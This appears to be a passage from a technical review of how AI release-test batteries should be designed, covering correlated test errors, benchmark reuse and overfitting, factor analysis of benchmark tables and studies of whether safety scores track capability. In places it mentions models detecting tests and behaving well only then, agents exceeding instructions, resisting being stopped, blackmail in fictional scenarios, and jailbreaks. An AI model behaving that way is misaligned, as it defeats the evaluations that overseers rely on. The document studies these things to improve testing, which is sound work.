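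Each added floor makes a release rule more likely to block a sound model. In the FDA's example, a drug that works has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests and a 64% chance of passing both. It would have only an 11% chance of passing ten such tests. Raising the overall chance back to 80% would require a sound candidate to have about a 98% chance of passing each of the ten, which takes a little over twice as much data per test.

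### Missed dangers

Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, and the developer holds back any model that fails at least one. If the errors are independent, all three tests miss the model only 0.8% of the time. If the errors share one cause, all three still miss it 20% of the time, and the extra two tests add no protection. Evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested, could be such a cause, since a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will pass all three. A shared automatic grader could be another, if it misses the same kind of violation in every test.

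A partly shared cause of misses is nearly as bad as a fully shared one. Suppose 10% of dangerous models recognise every test and pass, and each test independently misses one in nine of the others. Each test still has a 20% miss rate, as before, but 10.1% of dangerous models pass all three. Adding more tests with the same weakness wouldn't bring that below 10%.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, works out what shared errors cost when a developer has many candidates to screen. He calls a candidate acceptable if it meets the developer's requirement, and gives candidate $i$ a hidden score on test $j$:

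$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\rho}\,\theta_i + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a random quantity shared by all of a candidate's tests, $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is a random quantity drawn anew for each test, and $\rho$ is the correlation between hidden scores on different tests, both among acceptable candidates and among unacceptable ones. A candidate passes a test if its hidden score on that test exceeds a threshold. In the main example, an unacceptable candidate passes any one test 30% of the time, an acceptable one fails it 5% of the time, and there are 100 unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one. The developer releases only candidates that pass every test, and wants 99% of those to be acceptable.

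| Correlation ρ | Tests needed | Acceptable candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured. The ratio of 100 to one might suit a developer choosing among hundreds of checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), but it is very pessimistic for a finished flagship model. With nine acceptable candidates for each unacceptable one, the same formula requires only three independent tests. The sensitivity to correlation applies more generally. If a developer screens 500 checkpoints with 12 tests and accepts only those that pass all 12, Pollanen finds that 94% of the accepted checkpoints are acceptable at a correlation of 0.2, but only 62% at 0.4.

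Correlation between tests also determines whether a developer can allow a few failures. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes meets the 99% target and keeps nearly every acceptable candidate. At a correlation of 0.3, even requiring all 20 does not meet the target. Counting passes makes sense only for several imperfect tests of the same property, and Pollanen warns that mandatory requirements belong in separate checks. A developer could reasonably require a model to pass four out of five tests of deception, but could not let those passes excuse a failure on bioweapons.

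### Breadth against precision

A developer with 2,000 questions could put them all into one test or divide them among ten tests of 200. At 50% accuracy, where chance variation is greatest, the long test has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points and each short test about 3.5. The average of the ten short tests has the same standard error as the long test, so the developer loses precision only when it interprets the short tests separately.

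The better arrangement depends on where a new model has become worse. The table gives the chance of detecting two kinds of decline, at an overall false-alarm rate of about 5%. The ten separate tests use a Bonferroni correction, and the long test covers one of the ten areas.

| Decline from old to new model | One long test | Ten tests, average only | Ten tests, read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points in all ten areas | 94% | 94% | 45% |
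| 20 points in one area that the long test doesn't cover | 5% | 35% | 92% |

A team that expects any problem to show up in every test should focus on measuring the average precisely. But a dangerous change can show up in only a few tests, for example when further training makes a model better at writing code and less willing to stop when a user tells it to. Checking both the average and the separate results helps detect both kinds of problem, but produces a few more false alarms.

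The number of questions can overstate a test's precision. If 2,000 questions come in groups of ten about the same document, a model that misunderstands one document may get all ten wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard error that accounts for such groups. It also describes comparing two models question by question on the same set, which makes the comparison more precise by removing the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Safety tests on which models rarely fail are also more precise than the table assumes. At 95% accuracy, a test of 200 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

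### Reusing the battery during development

These error rates assume that the developer runs the battery once, on a model it chose without looking at the results. But a team may run it on every checkpoint. Suppose ten checkpoints each stay within scope 88% of the time. On 100 tasks, each has a 33% chance of clearing the floor of 90, and if their errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one clears it. The real figure would be lower because checkpoints of the same model make many of the same mistakes, but the floor is still much weaker than the team thinks if it releases whichever checkpoint passes.

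The problem is worse when the team uses each result to decide what to train next, because later models are then partly shaped by the quirks of one set of questions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the statistical guarantee for a reused test set becomes exponentially worse in the number of models tested. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a remedy called the Ladder for competitions with a single score. It publishes a new score only if it beats the best so far by a clear margin, so developers can't build on small lucky gains.

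Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection can fail when there are several criteria. In their setting, developers submit $k$ models in turn to a benchmark with $d$ criteria and a hidden test set. With each submission, someone chooses how to weight the criteria, and the benchmark returns an estimate of the best true score so far under those weights. Both the models and the weights may depend on earlier answers. Allouah and Duchi ask how large the test set must be for all the answers to be accurate, however the developers behave. For a fixed, small margin of error, the size $n_\star$ grows as

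$$n_\star = \begin{cases} \Theta_d(\log k) & \text{for any fixed } d\\ \Theta(\sqrt{k}) & \text{when } d \ge C\log k \end{cases}$$

where Θ means "in proportion to" for large $k$, and $C$ is a constant. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten. Between the two cases, the cost of reuse rises exponentially with the number of criteria. With a single ranking, few submissions can set a clear new record. With freely chosen weights, a long series of models can each be the best under some weighting, and every new best gives away a little more about the hidden questions.

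The negative result also applies to a team that sees every score for every checkpoint, because that team has more information than this setting allows. The theorem doesn't specify $C$, so we can't use it to determine whether ten tests are already too many or how many questions a given team needs. But it implies that a battery large enough for one comparison may be far too small after thousands of checkpoints. Reusing the battery does much less harm if developers see comparisons on only one criterion at a time. The worst case then reaches $\sqrt{k}$ only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

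Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission used a random rule to send each question to one of two existing models, and the attacker then combined the rules that appeared to do well. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The final system then came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials on average. When the attacker saw only average scores that set a new record, this happened in 49% of trials.

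The attack took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions and was designed to exploit chance, which ordinary developers don't set out to do. When researchers retested image classifiers on new pictures, their relative positions largely held, and a study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions found little serious overfitting. But that evidence comes mainly from single scores, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development with richer feedback leads to overfitting. The simplest precaution is to keep a separate set of questions for the final decision and run the release candidate on it once. The industry consortium MLCommons provides some of the same protection for its safety benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025), by periodically refreshing the test and threatening to exclude developers who raise their scores without making their systems correspondingly safer.

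### A few floors and many diagnostic results

A release team should set a small number of minimum scores before it sees any results. If a sound model has a 95% chance of meeting each minimum, and the results are independent, it has an 81% chance of meeting all four minimums but only a 36% chance of meeting all 20. The team should also decide in advance how many tasks each test will include, where the burden of proof lies and how retesting will work, because a team that settles these afterwards can choose whichever version the model passes.

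Not every measure should have a floor. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a language-model application that must meet five floors, including a 95% pass rate on safety tests and a response time under 15 seconds for nearly all requests. The safety floor is easy to defend, but many users would accept a slower answer if it were better, so speed could go into an average instead. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends first setting hard limits on catastrophic events and rule violations, then finding the best combination of success, speed and cost within those limits.

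The remaining tests can serve as diagnostics, which help people find and understand problems. In the *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a release check for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, the developer sets each measure to "observe", "review" or "block". A failure on a "review" measure sends the case to a person. Certain failures, such as revealing personal data, block the release even if someone has set that measure to "observe" by mistake. Developers should investigate any unexpectedly bad diagnostic result and should never let an unexpectedly good one make up for a score below the floor on another test.

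For each serious danger, a developer should use tests that would fail for different reasons. To find out whether an agent exceeds its instructions, the developer could combine a scripted test, a review of logs from its staff's everyday use, and an attack by outsiders who bring their own tools and grade the results by hand. If the model recognises the scripted test and behaves well on it, the logs may still show it exceeding its instructions, and a faulty automatic grader can't affect the outsiders' findings. A second scripted test with the same grader would add much less, even on a different subject.

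Developers need to know whether the dangerous models that pass one test also pass the next. They will mostly have to judge this by reasoning about causes, because the data to measure it hardly exist. In one of Pollanen's examples, certifying a set of tests without assuming a statistical model takes about 221,000 candidates already known to be unacceptable. Public score tables can't replace these candidates, since two tests may correlate across all models because some models are better than others.

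## Studies of score tables: how far one general factor explains results

If every benchmark ranked language models in the same order, a developer would only need to run one. Researchers have measured how close published results come to this by analysing tables with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most use factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for mental tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one such test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability was the reason. In statistical terms, this is a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. In people it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The figure is usually higher for language models.

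### What factor analysis does

The analyst first puts every benchmark on the same scale, by subtracting the column's mean from each score and dividing by the column's standard deviation. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model. Next, the analyst calculates the correlation between each pair of columns, and looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce those correlations. With a single factor, the assumption is

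$$z_{mj} = \lambda_j f_m + e_{mj}$$

Here $z_{mj}$ is model $m$'s standardised score on benchmark $j$, and $f_m$ is the model's level on the factor. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, and $e_{mj}$ is the part of the score specific to that benchmark, including chance. If the assumption holds, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings.

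In an invented example, three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 (mathematics), 0.8 (science) and 0.7 (coding) on the general factor. Each pair should correlate at the product of its loadings, which is 0.72 for mathematics and science, 0.63 for mathematics and coding, and 0.56 for science and coding. An analyst sees only these correlations and has to work back to the loadings. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third gives 0.81, the square of the mathematics loading. The factor therefore accounts for 81% of the variation in mathematics scores, and the other 19% is specific to that test.

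With a fourth benchmark, the analyst can test whether one factor is enough. If instruction following has a loading of 0.6 and coding has a loading of 0.7, the two should correlate at 0.42, the product of their loadings. If they actually correlate at 0.75, they share something the factor doesn't explain, and the analyst may add a second factor for it.

Studies report a factor's share of total variance or its share of common variance, and the two percentages are easy to confuse. Total variance is all the variation in the scores, including what is specific to each test. In the three-test example, the factor's share of it is 65%, the average of 81%, 64% and 49%. Common variance is only the variation that all the extracted factors together account for. If the analyst extracts only one factor, its share of common variance is always 100%, so this percentage is informative only when there are several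 factors.

Some researchers use principal component analysis instead. It finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that differs most between models, then a second sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on, without separating shared variation from peculiar variation. The size of a component is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. If all $p$ benchmarks correlate with one another at $r$, the first component's share of total variance is

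$$\frac{1 + (p-1)\,r}{p}$$

If twelve benchmarks all correlated with one another at 0.73, the first principal component would explain 75% of the variance. A finding that one dimension accounts for three-quarters of the differences between models therefore largely restates the average correlation.

### Early findings

The first studies of language models disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one general factor, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Their factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters, so a high score on it was partly a sign of a large model. Zhu (2026) reports all these figures in *One Capability or Many*.

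Burnell and colleagues had barely more models than tasks, which makes any set of factors unstable. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, calls their reported fit poor. Ilić and Gignac had a much better sample but interpreted the general factor cautiously. According to Krakauer, they took it as a sign of achievement, meaning what a model has learned, rather than of intelligence.

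### Recent tables

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, for every pair among 17 benchmarks (15, according to its method note). The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. The method note has the last two figures swapped, apparently by mistake, but they are close either way. Even benchmarks in different fields, such as coding and mathematics, therefore tend to rank models in a similar order.

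With a correlation of 0.73, the ranking on one benchmark predicts only about half of the variation in the ranking on another (0.73² ≈ 0.53). Some pairs of benchmarks may have had only five models in common, the minimum that Epoch AI required. Two unrelated rankings of five models reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed results from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and adapted three tests from neuropsychology to try to measure something different. Across ten models, the overall score on the new tests still correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks.

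Scores on one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had almost no correlation with that average (0.09) but correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a separate test of abstract visual reasoning. The second figure comes from only six models, so it is only a hint that some abilities lie outside the general factor. Still, a developer who looked only at the average would miss this kind of result.

### Model size and release date

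Mixing strong and weak models in one table is enough to produce high correlations between tests. Suppose two tests are uncorrelated among models of the same generation. On each test, scores within a generation have a standard deviation of 5 points, and new models average 20 points more than old ones. In a table with equal numbers of old and new models, the correlation between the tests would be 0.8. Yet a developer comparing its new model with a competitor's from the same month could not use the difference on one test to predict the difference on the other.

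Real tables have this problem to different degrees. Epoch AI points out that METR's time-horizon results cover models released from 2019 (GPT-2 XL) to 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5), and models that far apart rank in a similar order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, another benchmark in the same collection, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of the other benchmarks.

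Kearns measured how much of the overlap comes from model size, using 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 sets of puzzles from one collection, BIG-Bench Hard. Rank correlations between pairs of sets averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Kearns then fitted a curve to each set that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters. The gaps between actual and predicted scores had an average correlation of 0.48 between sets. Size accounts for some of the overlap, but a model that does better than its size would suggest on one set also tends to do so on others.

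Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best understood as a stand-in for size. In a plain factor analysis, the largest of five factors accounted for 72% of the common variance. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size, the largest accounted for only 41%. However, Kearns had also converted the scores to a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range, and that conversion alone, without size, also gave 41%. The change of scale explains the drop, so this comparison is weak evidence about size.

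Krakauer analysed 19 models with results on five well-known benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance in scores, and 77% after Krakauer removed the effect of release date by subtracting each benchmark's straight-line trend over time.

Krakauer's second claim, which the paper's title refers to, is that the general factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer connects the decline with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and do especially well on hard mathematics and science. That may be right, but four models are too few to establish it. Even if their scores on the four tests had been unrelated, the first component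 would typically have accounted for about 60% of the variance. The 64% is therefore compatible with either no general factor or a fairly strong one. Krakauer calls the results provisional because the samples are so small. In Zhu's table from July 2026, with 96 models and 12 benchmarks, the first component still accounts for 79%.

Krakauer also sees specialisation beneath the general factor. With the first component removed, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (+0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (+0.53). These positive correlations are more informative than the negative ones, which made up seven of the ten between the five benchmarks. Removing the component makes negative correlations unavoidable, because what remains of a model's scores has to roughly cancel out across the benchmarks. The ten correlations averaged −0.24, and with five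 benchmarks of equal weight the average would be −0.25 even if only noise remained.

### Why the number of factors varies

Published counts run from one factor to eight. The highest comes from Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
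| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning the factor accounts for more variation than a single benchmark does. Parallel analysis keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from a table of random numbers of the same size. The Bayesian information criterion adds a factor whenever the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty for complexity. On Zhu's table, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis both keep one factor, while the Bayesian criterion selects four.

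Parallel analysis is very strict when the first dimension is strong. The eigenvalues in Zhu's table must add up to 12, and the first is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven. To be kept, the second had to reach 1.57, nearly two-thirds of that remainder, but it was 0.91. Parallel analysis is more lenient when a table covers many models, because chance correlations are then smaller. With 4,395 models and 19 tests, random numbers give eigenvalues barely above 1.1, which helps to explain why Kearns kept five factors.

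The choice of tests also affects the result. Maimon and colleagues included summarisation, dialogue, legal questions and tests of social bias, so their scores could vary in more ways. They checked their choice of eight factors by trying other numbers. With six or seven, distinct skills merged, and with nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant. They do not claim that eight is the only correct number. They also found that 12 of the 44 tasks were enough to estimate a new model's results on the whole set, with a mean squared error of 0.095 on standardised scores, or roughly a tenth of the variation. A developer could apparently run far fewer ability tests and lose little information, provided that it keeps several scores from them.

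Knowing the number of factors is little help in judging whether an average is good enough for a particular decision. The second dimension in Zhu's table accounts for about 8% of the total variance, too little to be retained under parallel analysis. Two models with the same average could still differ on that dimension in a way that matters to a customer.

### One ability, or many that rise together

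A general factor found in the scores of existing models may not hold for a new model being considered for release. Whether it does depends on why the scores rise together, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and have risen together only because developers worked on each one.

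Score tables would look much the same whether scores on different benchmarks must rise together or do so only because of what developers choose to train for. In the second case, a developer can break the pattern at any time by changing its training. Its new model might have a much better coding score and an unchanged mathematics score, and an index calibrated on earlier models would give inaccurate estimates of both.

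Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent view in the second component of its data, which was on the border of statistical significance. The first component explained about half the variance. Models scored high on the second component if they did well at operating software and office tasks but badly on video, images and the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. This fits Anthropic's known focus on agents and coding. The evidence is thin because many results were missing and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar cases, which can make a weak pattern look more regular than it is.

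### Do economic benchmarks form a factor of their own?

Zhu tested both structure and prediction on the same data, asking whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything beyond general ability. The data are a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, with 548 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Zhu kept the 421 with results on at least eight benchmarks, and used 12 benchmarks in all. The four economic ones are GDPval (professional tasks, scored by comparing two models' work), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks), τ²-Bench (agents that use tools while talking to a customer) and τ³-Banking (banking workflows with many steps). The main tests use only the 96 configurations with results on all 12.

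Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, one of them in two parts, with a threshold for each. According to the file dates, the plan was complete 59 minutes before the data arrived. Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards, so the evidence that the plan came first is weaker than if it had been registered in advance.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
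| That factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505 | Yes |
| Removing the date trend weakens it | Fall of at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | It keeps one factor in total | No |
| Several factors predict economic results better than an index | Interval above zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055); three of four clearly improve | Yes, with linear methods |

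One factor clearly dominates, but its exact share depends on how the scores are analyzed. The 74.5% figure comes from extracting three factors, although parallel analysis supports only one. The share rises to 90.2% with one row per model instead of one per configuration, and to 94.5% with rank correlations.

About half of the variation on the leading factor is associated with release date, so a leaderboard that includes models from different years largely sorts them by age. After Zhu removed the date trend, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which is too wide to distinguish a large effect from none. Zhu stresses that the trend includes real progress. Subtracting it shows how far benchmark results agree once the models' age is taken into account, but doesn't correct the scores.

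Parallel analysis found no economic factor partly because the method is strict. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one (0.50 to 1.01). A harder set of command-line tasks (0.82) and a test of factual knowledge (0.69) also loaded most heavily on it. The factor may reflect work as an agent more than economic value. Zhu presents it as an exploratory result that needs to be confirmed on new data.

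### Does a set of scores predict better than its average?

Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its results from the other 11. Zhu split the 96 configurations into five groups and predicted each group's results using factors and a rule estimated from the other four, so no configuration's result influenced the rule that predicted it. One version of the rule used only the mean of the 11 scores, and the other used three factor scores. Both used ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns.

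The mean alone explained 77% of the variation in the hidden results, and the three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the mean alone reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. On a benchmark with a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would fall from 7.1 points to 6.5.

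So the separate results contained only a little more information than their average. The gain was about the same with one row per model (0.038) and grew to 0.059 with five factors. It was slightly larger on the eight other benchmarks (0.048 on average), so it reflects differences among benchmarks in general rather than anything specific to paid work. The gain also doesn't show that running an economic benchmark adds anything, because the other three economic benchmarks were always among the predictors. Zhu did not hide all four at once, which would have been a harder test.

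The result reversed when Zhu used two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions about their scores and predict an average for each group. With these methods, the three factors did worse than the mean on all four benchmarks, by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting. With elastic net, a linear method like ridge regression, the three factors again did better than the mean, by 0.036.

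The linear results deserve more weight, because the trees predicted less accurately even from the mean alone. A likely reason for the reversal is that a linear rule can easily combine three factor scores into an overall level, whereas a tree needs many small splits to do so. Each rule also had only about 77 configurations to learn from. Still, the plan hadn't specified which method would count, which weakens the claim that the study confirmed a hypothesis set in advance. The reversal also matters for release teams, because extra results improve a judgement only if the people or the formula combining them do it well. With few past models to learn from, a complicated way of reading six results may do worse than a simple average.

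Neither rule could replace the hidden test when a decision depends on that test's result. Suppose a model's predicted score is half a standard deviation below a danger threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve, the actual score has about a 15% chance of being above the threshold when the prediction comes from the mean, and a 12% chance when it comes from the factors. Running the test would remove most of that uncertainty.

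### The precedent from hiring

Personnel psychologists have studied the same question for much longer, and they compare test scores with an outcome outside the tests, job performance. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, reviewed 85 years of research on hiring methods. They estimated that tests of general mental ability correlate at 0.51 with job performance. Adding a structured interview or a sample of the actual work raised the combined correlation to 0.63. Adding instead an integrity test, which covers honesty and rule-breaking at work, raised it to 0.65. The two tests together explained 42% of the variation in performance, compared with 26% for mental ability alone.

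On its own, the integrity test was a weaker predictor than the ability test. It added so much because its results were almost uncorrelated with ability. This is the strongest precedent for testing a model's conduct as well as its ability, but it applies only if conduct and ability are similarly unrelated in models.

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered the estimated correlation between general ability and job performance to 0.31, which corresponds to about 10% of the variation in performance. They ranked structured interviews first, at 0.42. Employers can observe the performance only of people they hired, who differ less from one another than all the applicants did. This narrower range lowers correlations, so earlier reviewers had adjusted them upwards, often too far, Sackett and colleagues argued. Tables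 of language models, by contrast, include many old, weak models that nobody would now consider releasing, which makes their correlations too high to apply to a choice between current models.

### What these tables leave out

These studies mostly predict benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, and they have no measure comparable to job performance. A flaw shared by all the benchmarks would make the general factor look stronger. For example, if some developers had trained their models on the questions of many public tests, those models would do well on all of them, and scores on the tests would correlate for a reason unrelated to usefulness or danger.

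Maimon and colleagues compared their scores with one outside measure, the ratings from users' blind comparisons of models on Chatbot Arena. Across 13 models, the plain average of the task scores correlated with those ratings at about 0.86, and the average of the eight factor scores at 0.73. A single question-answering task reached 0.97, but with 44 tasks and only 13 models, at least one task was likely to fit very well by chance. Still, these results don't support the idea that a more elaborate summary must be closer to what users value.

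Correlations also describe the typical model, and the model being considered for release may be an exception. Zhu's three factors, combined by ridge regression, accounted for 88% of the variation in GDPval scores, but one version of xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 1.14 standard deviations above the score they predicted, more than three times the typical error. If GDPval had measured a dangerous ability, the other 11 results would have made that model look safer than it was.

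Like the Artificial Analysis index, these tables consist almost entirely of tests of ability, and Kearns notes that the BIG-Bench Hard puzzles do not assess safety. The general factor in such a table would be just as strong even if models differed widely in how often they refuse harmful requests or exceed their instructions, and those differences were unrelated to general ability.

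## Studies of whether safety results follow general ability

Safety tests add little to an ability score if safety and ability scores rise and fall together. To check this, researchers have run both kinds of test on the same models and compared the rankings.

### The safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed the approach that later studies followed. They compared 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks and used each model's score on the first principal component, which captured about 71% of the variance, as its ability score. They then scored each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated its rank correlation with ability. They called correlations below 0.4 low; the ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

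The table shows some of their results. The last column is the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in ranks that ability accounts for.

| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with ability | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 0.89 | 79% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 | 68% |
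| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 66% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 39% |
| Treats groups alike in simulated decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 11% |
| Has confidence that matches its accuracy | RMS calibration error | 0.20 | 4% |
| Resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 | 10% |
| Avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 | 25% |
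| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 | 45% |
| Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 | 77% |

The calibration figure uses accuracy on one knowledge test, MMLU, instead of the combined ability score.

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety. A developer can do this with any test near the top of the table, because a bigger model will score higher on it without any safety work, but not with WMDP, where bigger models score worse. For a release team, however, a strong negative correlation makes a test as predictable as a strong positive one. A team that knows how able its model is already has a good idea of how the model will rank on WMDP, though it may still need the actual score, for example to check whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. Tests with correlations near zero, such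 as the ones for jailbreaks, discrimination and calibration, add the most to what the team already knows.

A test's name is a poor guide to how closely its scores follow general ability. BBQ, a bias benchmark, asks questions about people from different social groups. Its scores correlate with ability at −0.37 when the passage leaves the answer open, but at 0.77 when the passage contains the answer, because the model then mainly has to read carefully. Ren and colleagues criticize developers, including Google DeepMind, for still presenting results from questions answered in the passage as evidence of safety. The scoring rule matters as much as the questions. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy and correlates with it at 0.96.

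Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also publish its correlation with ability, and that developers claim an improvement in safety only when it goes beyond what greater ability brings. They accept that some safety properties improve with ability. A medical chatbot that knows more pharmacology, for example, will suggest fewer dangerous doses, and its users are safer even if the developer did no safety work. Ren and colleagues expect such properties to improve in more capable models anyway, so they conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that will persist. A high correlation therefore makes a good result less informative to someone who has already seen the ability score, though it doesn't make the result false.

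The low correlations are uncertain. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.31 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.63 to 0.08, and the true uncertainty is larger because several of the models came from the same families. The models are also old; Llama 3 70B, from 2024, was among the strongest.

### Results on newer models

Later studies also find that safety results are only weakly related to general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models tend to do as agents in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between its safety score and users' ratings on Chatbot Arena. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores 15 models separately for capability and for avoiding harm in scenarios about human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score, yet it was barely better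 at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 lower on capability. *HEARSAYBENCH* uses its own measure of capability, which may differ from a general index.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, come closest to repeating the 2024 analysis on agents. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks, and built an ability score from MMLU and GPQA. They also measured how often models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the correlation between this measure and ability was −0.44, meaning more capable models tended to behave worse. When they extended the comparison to 40 models, the correlation was only −0.16.

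Resistance to jailbreaks correlated with ability at +0.34 across 41 models, whereas Ren and colleagues had found correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 on their three jailbreak tests. Developers may now put more safety training into their strongest models, which could explain the change of sign, but so could the different attacks used in the two studies. In both studies, ability explained less than a fifth of the variation in ranks.

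Wang and colleagues treat all their analyses as exploratory. In an early sample of seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the benchmarks, but in a larger sample of 18 models it was +0.02.

Their results also confirm that the scoring rule matters. In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, correlates with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that a model labels safe correlates at only 0.16. A worse problem with the official score is that a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 real models.

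### Independent information or noise

A safety test can have a low correlation with ability because it measures something else, or because it mostly measures noise. If $\rho$ is the correlation that two perfectly reliable tests would have, and their actual reliabilities are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the expected correlation is

$$r = \rho\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Suppose a safety test would correlate with ability at 0.8 if it were perfectly reliable, but its reliability is only 0.25. Even if ability were measured without error, the observed correlation would be 0.4. The test would look fairly independent of ability, although it would add almost nothing except chance variation. A low correlation with ability is therefore evidence that a safety test measures something separate only if the test is reliable.

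Repeating the same prompt is not enough to check a test of what models tend to do, because the result may depend on how the question is worded. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) measured this effect for stated preferences by asking eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory and human oversight. The five prompt formats included a choice between two described situations and a game in which collecting more points brings about the outcome. Each model went through every format five times.

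For each outcome, Hung calculated a generalisability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how far the differences between models would recur with new formats and new repeats:

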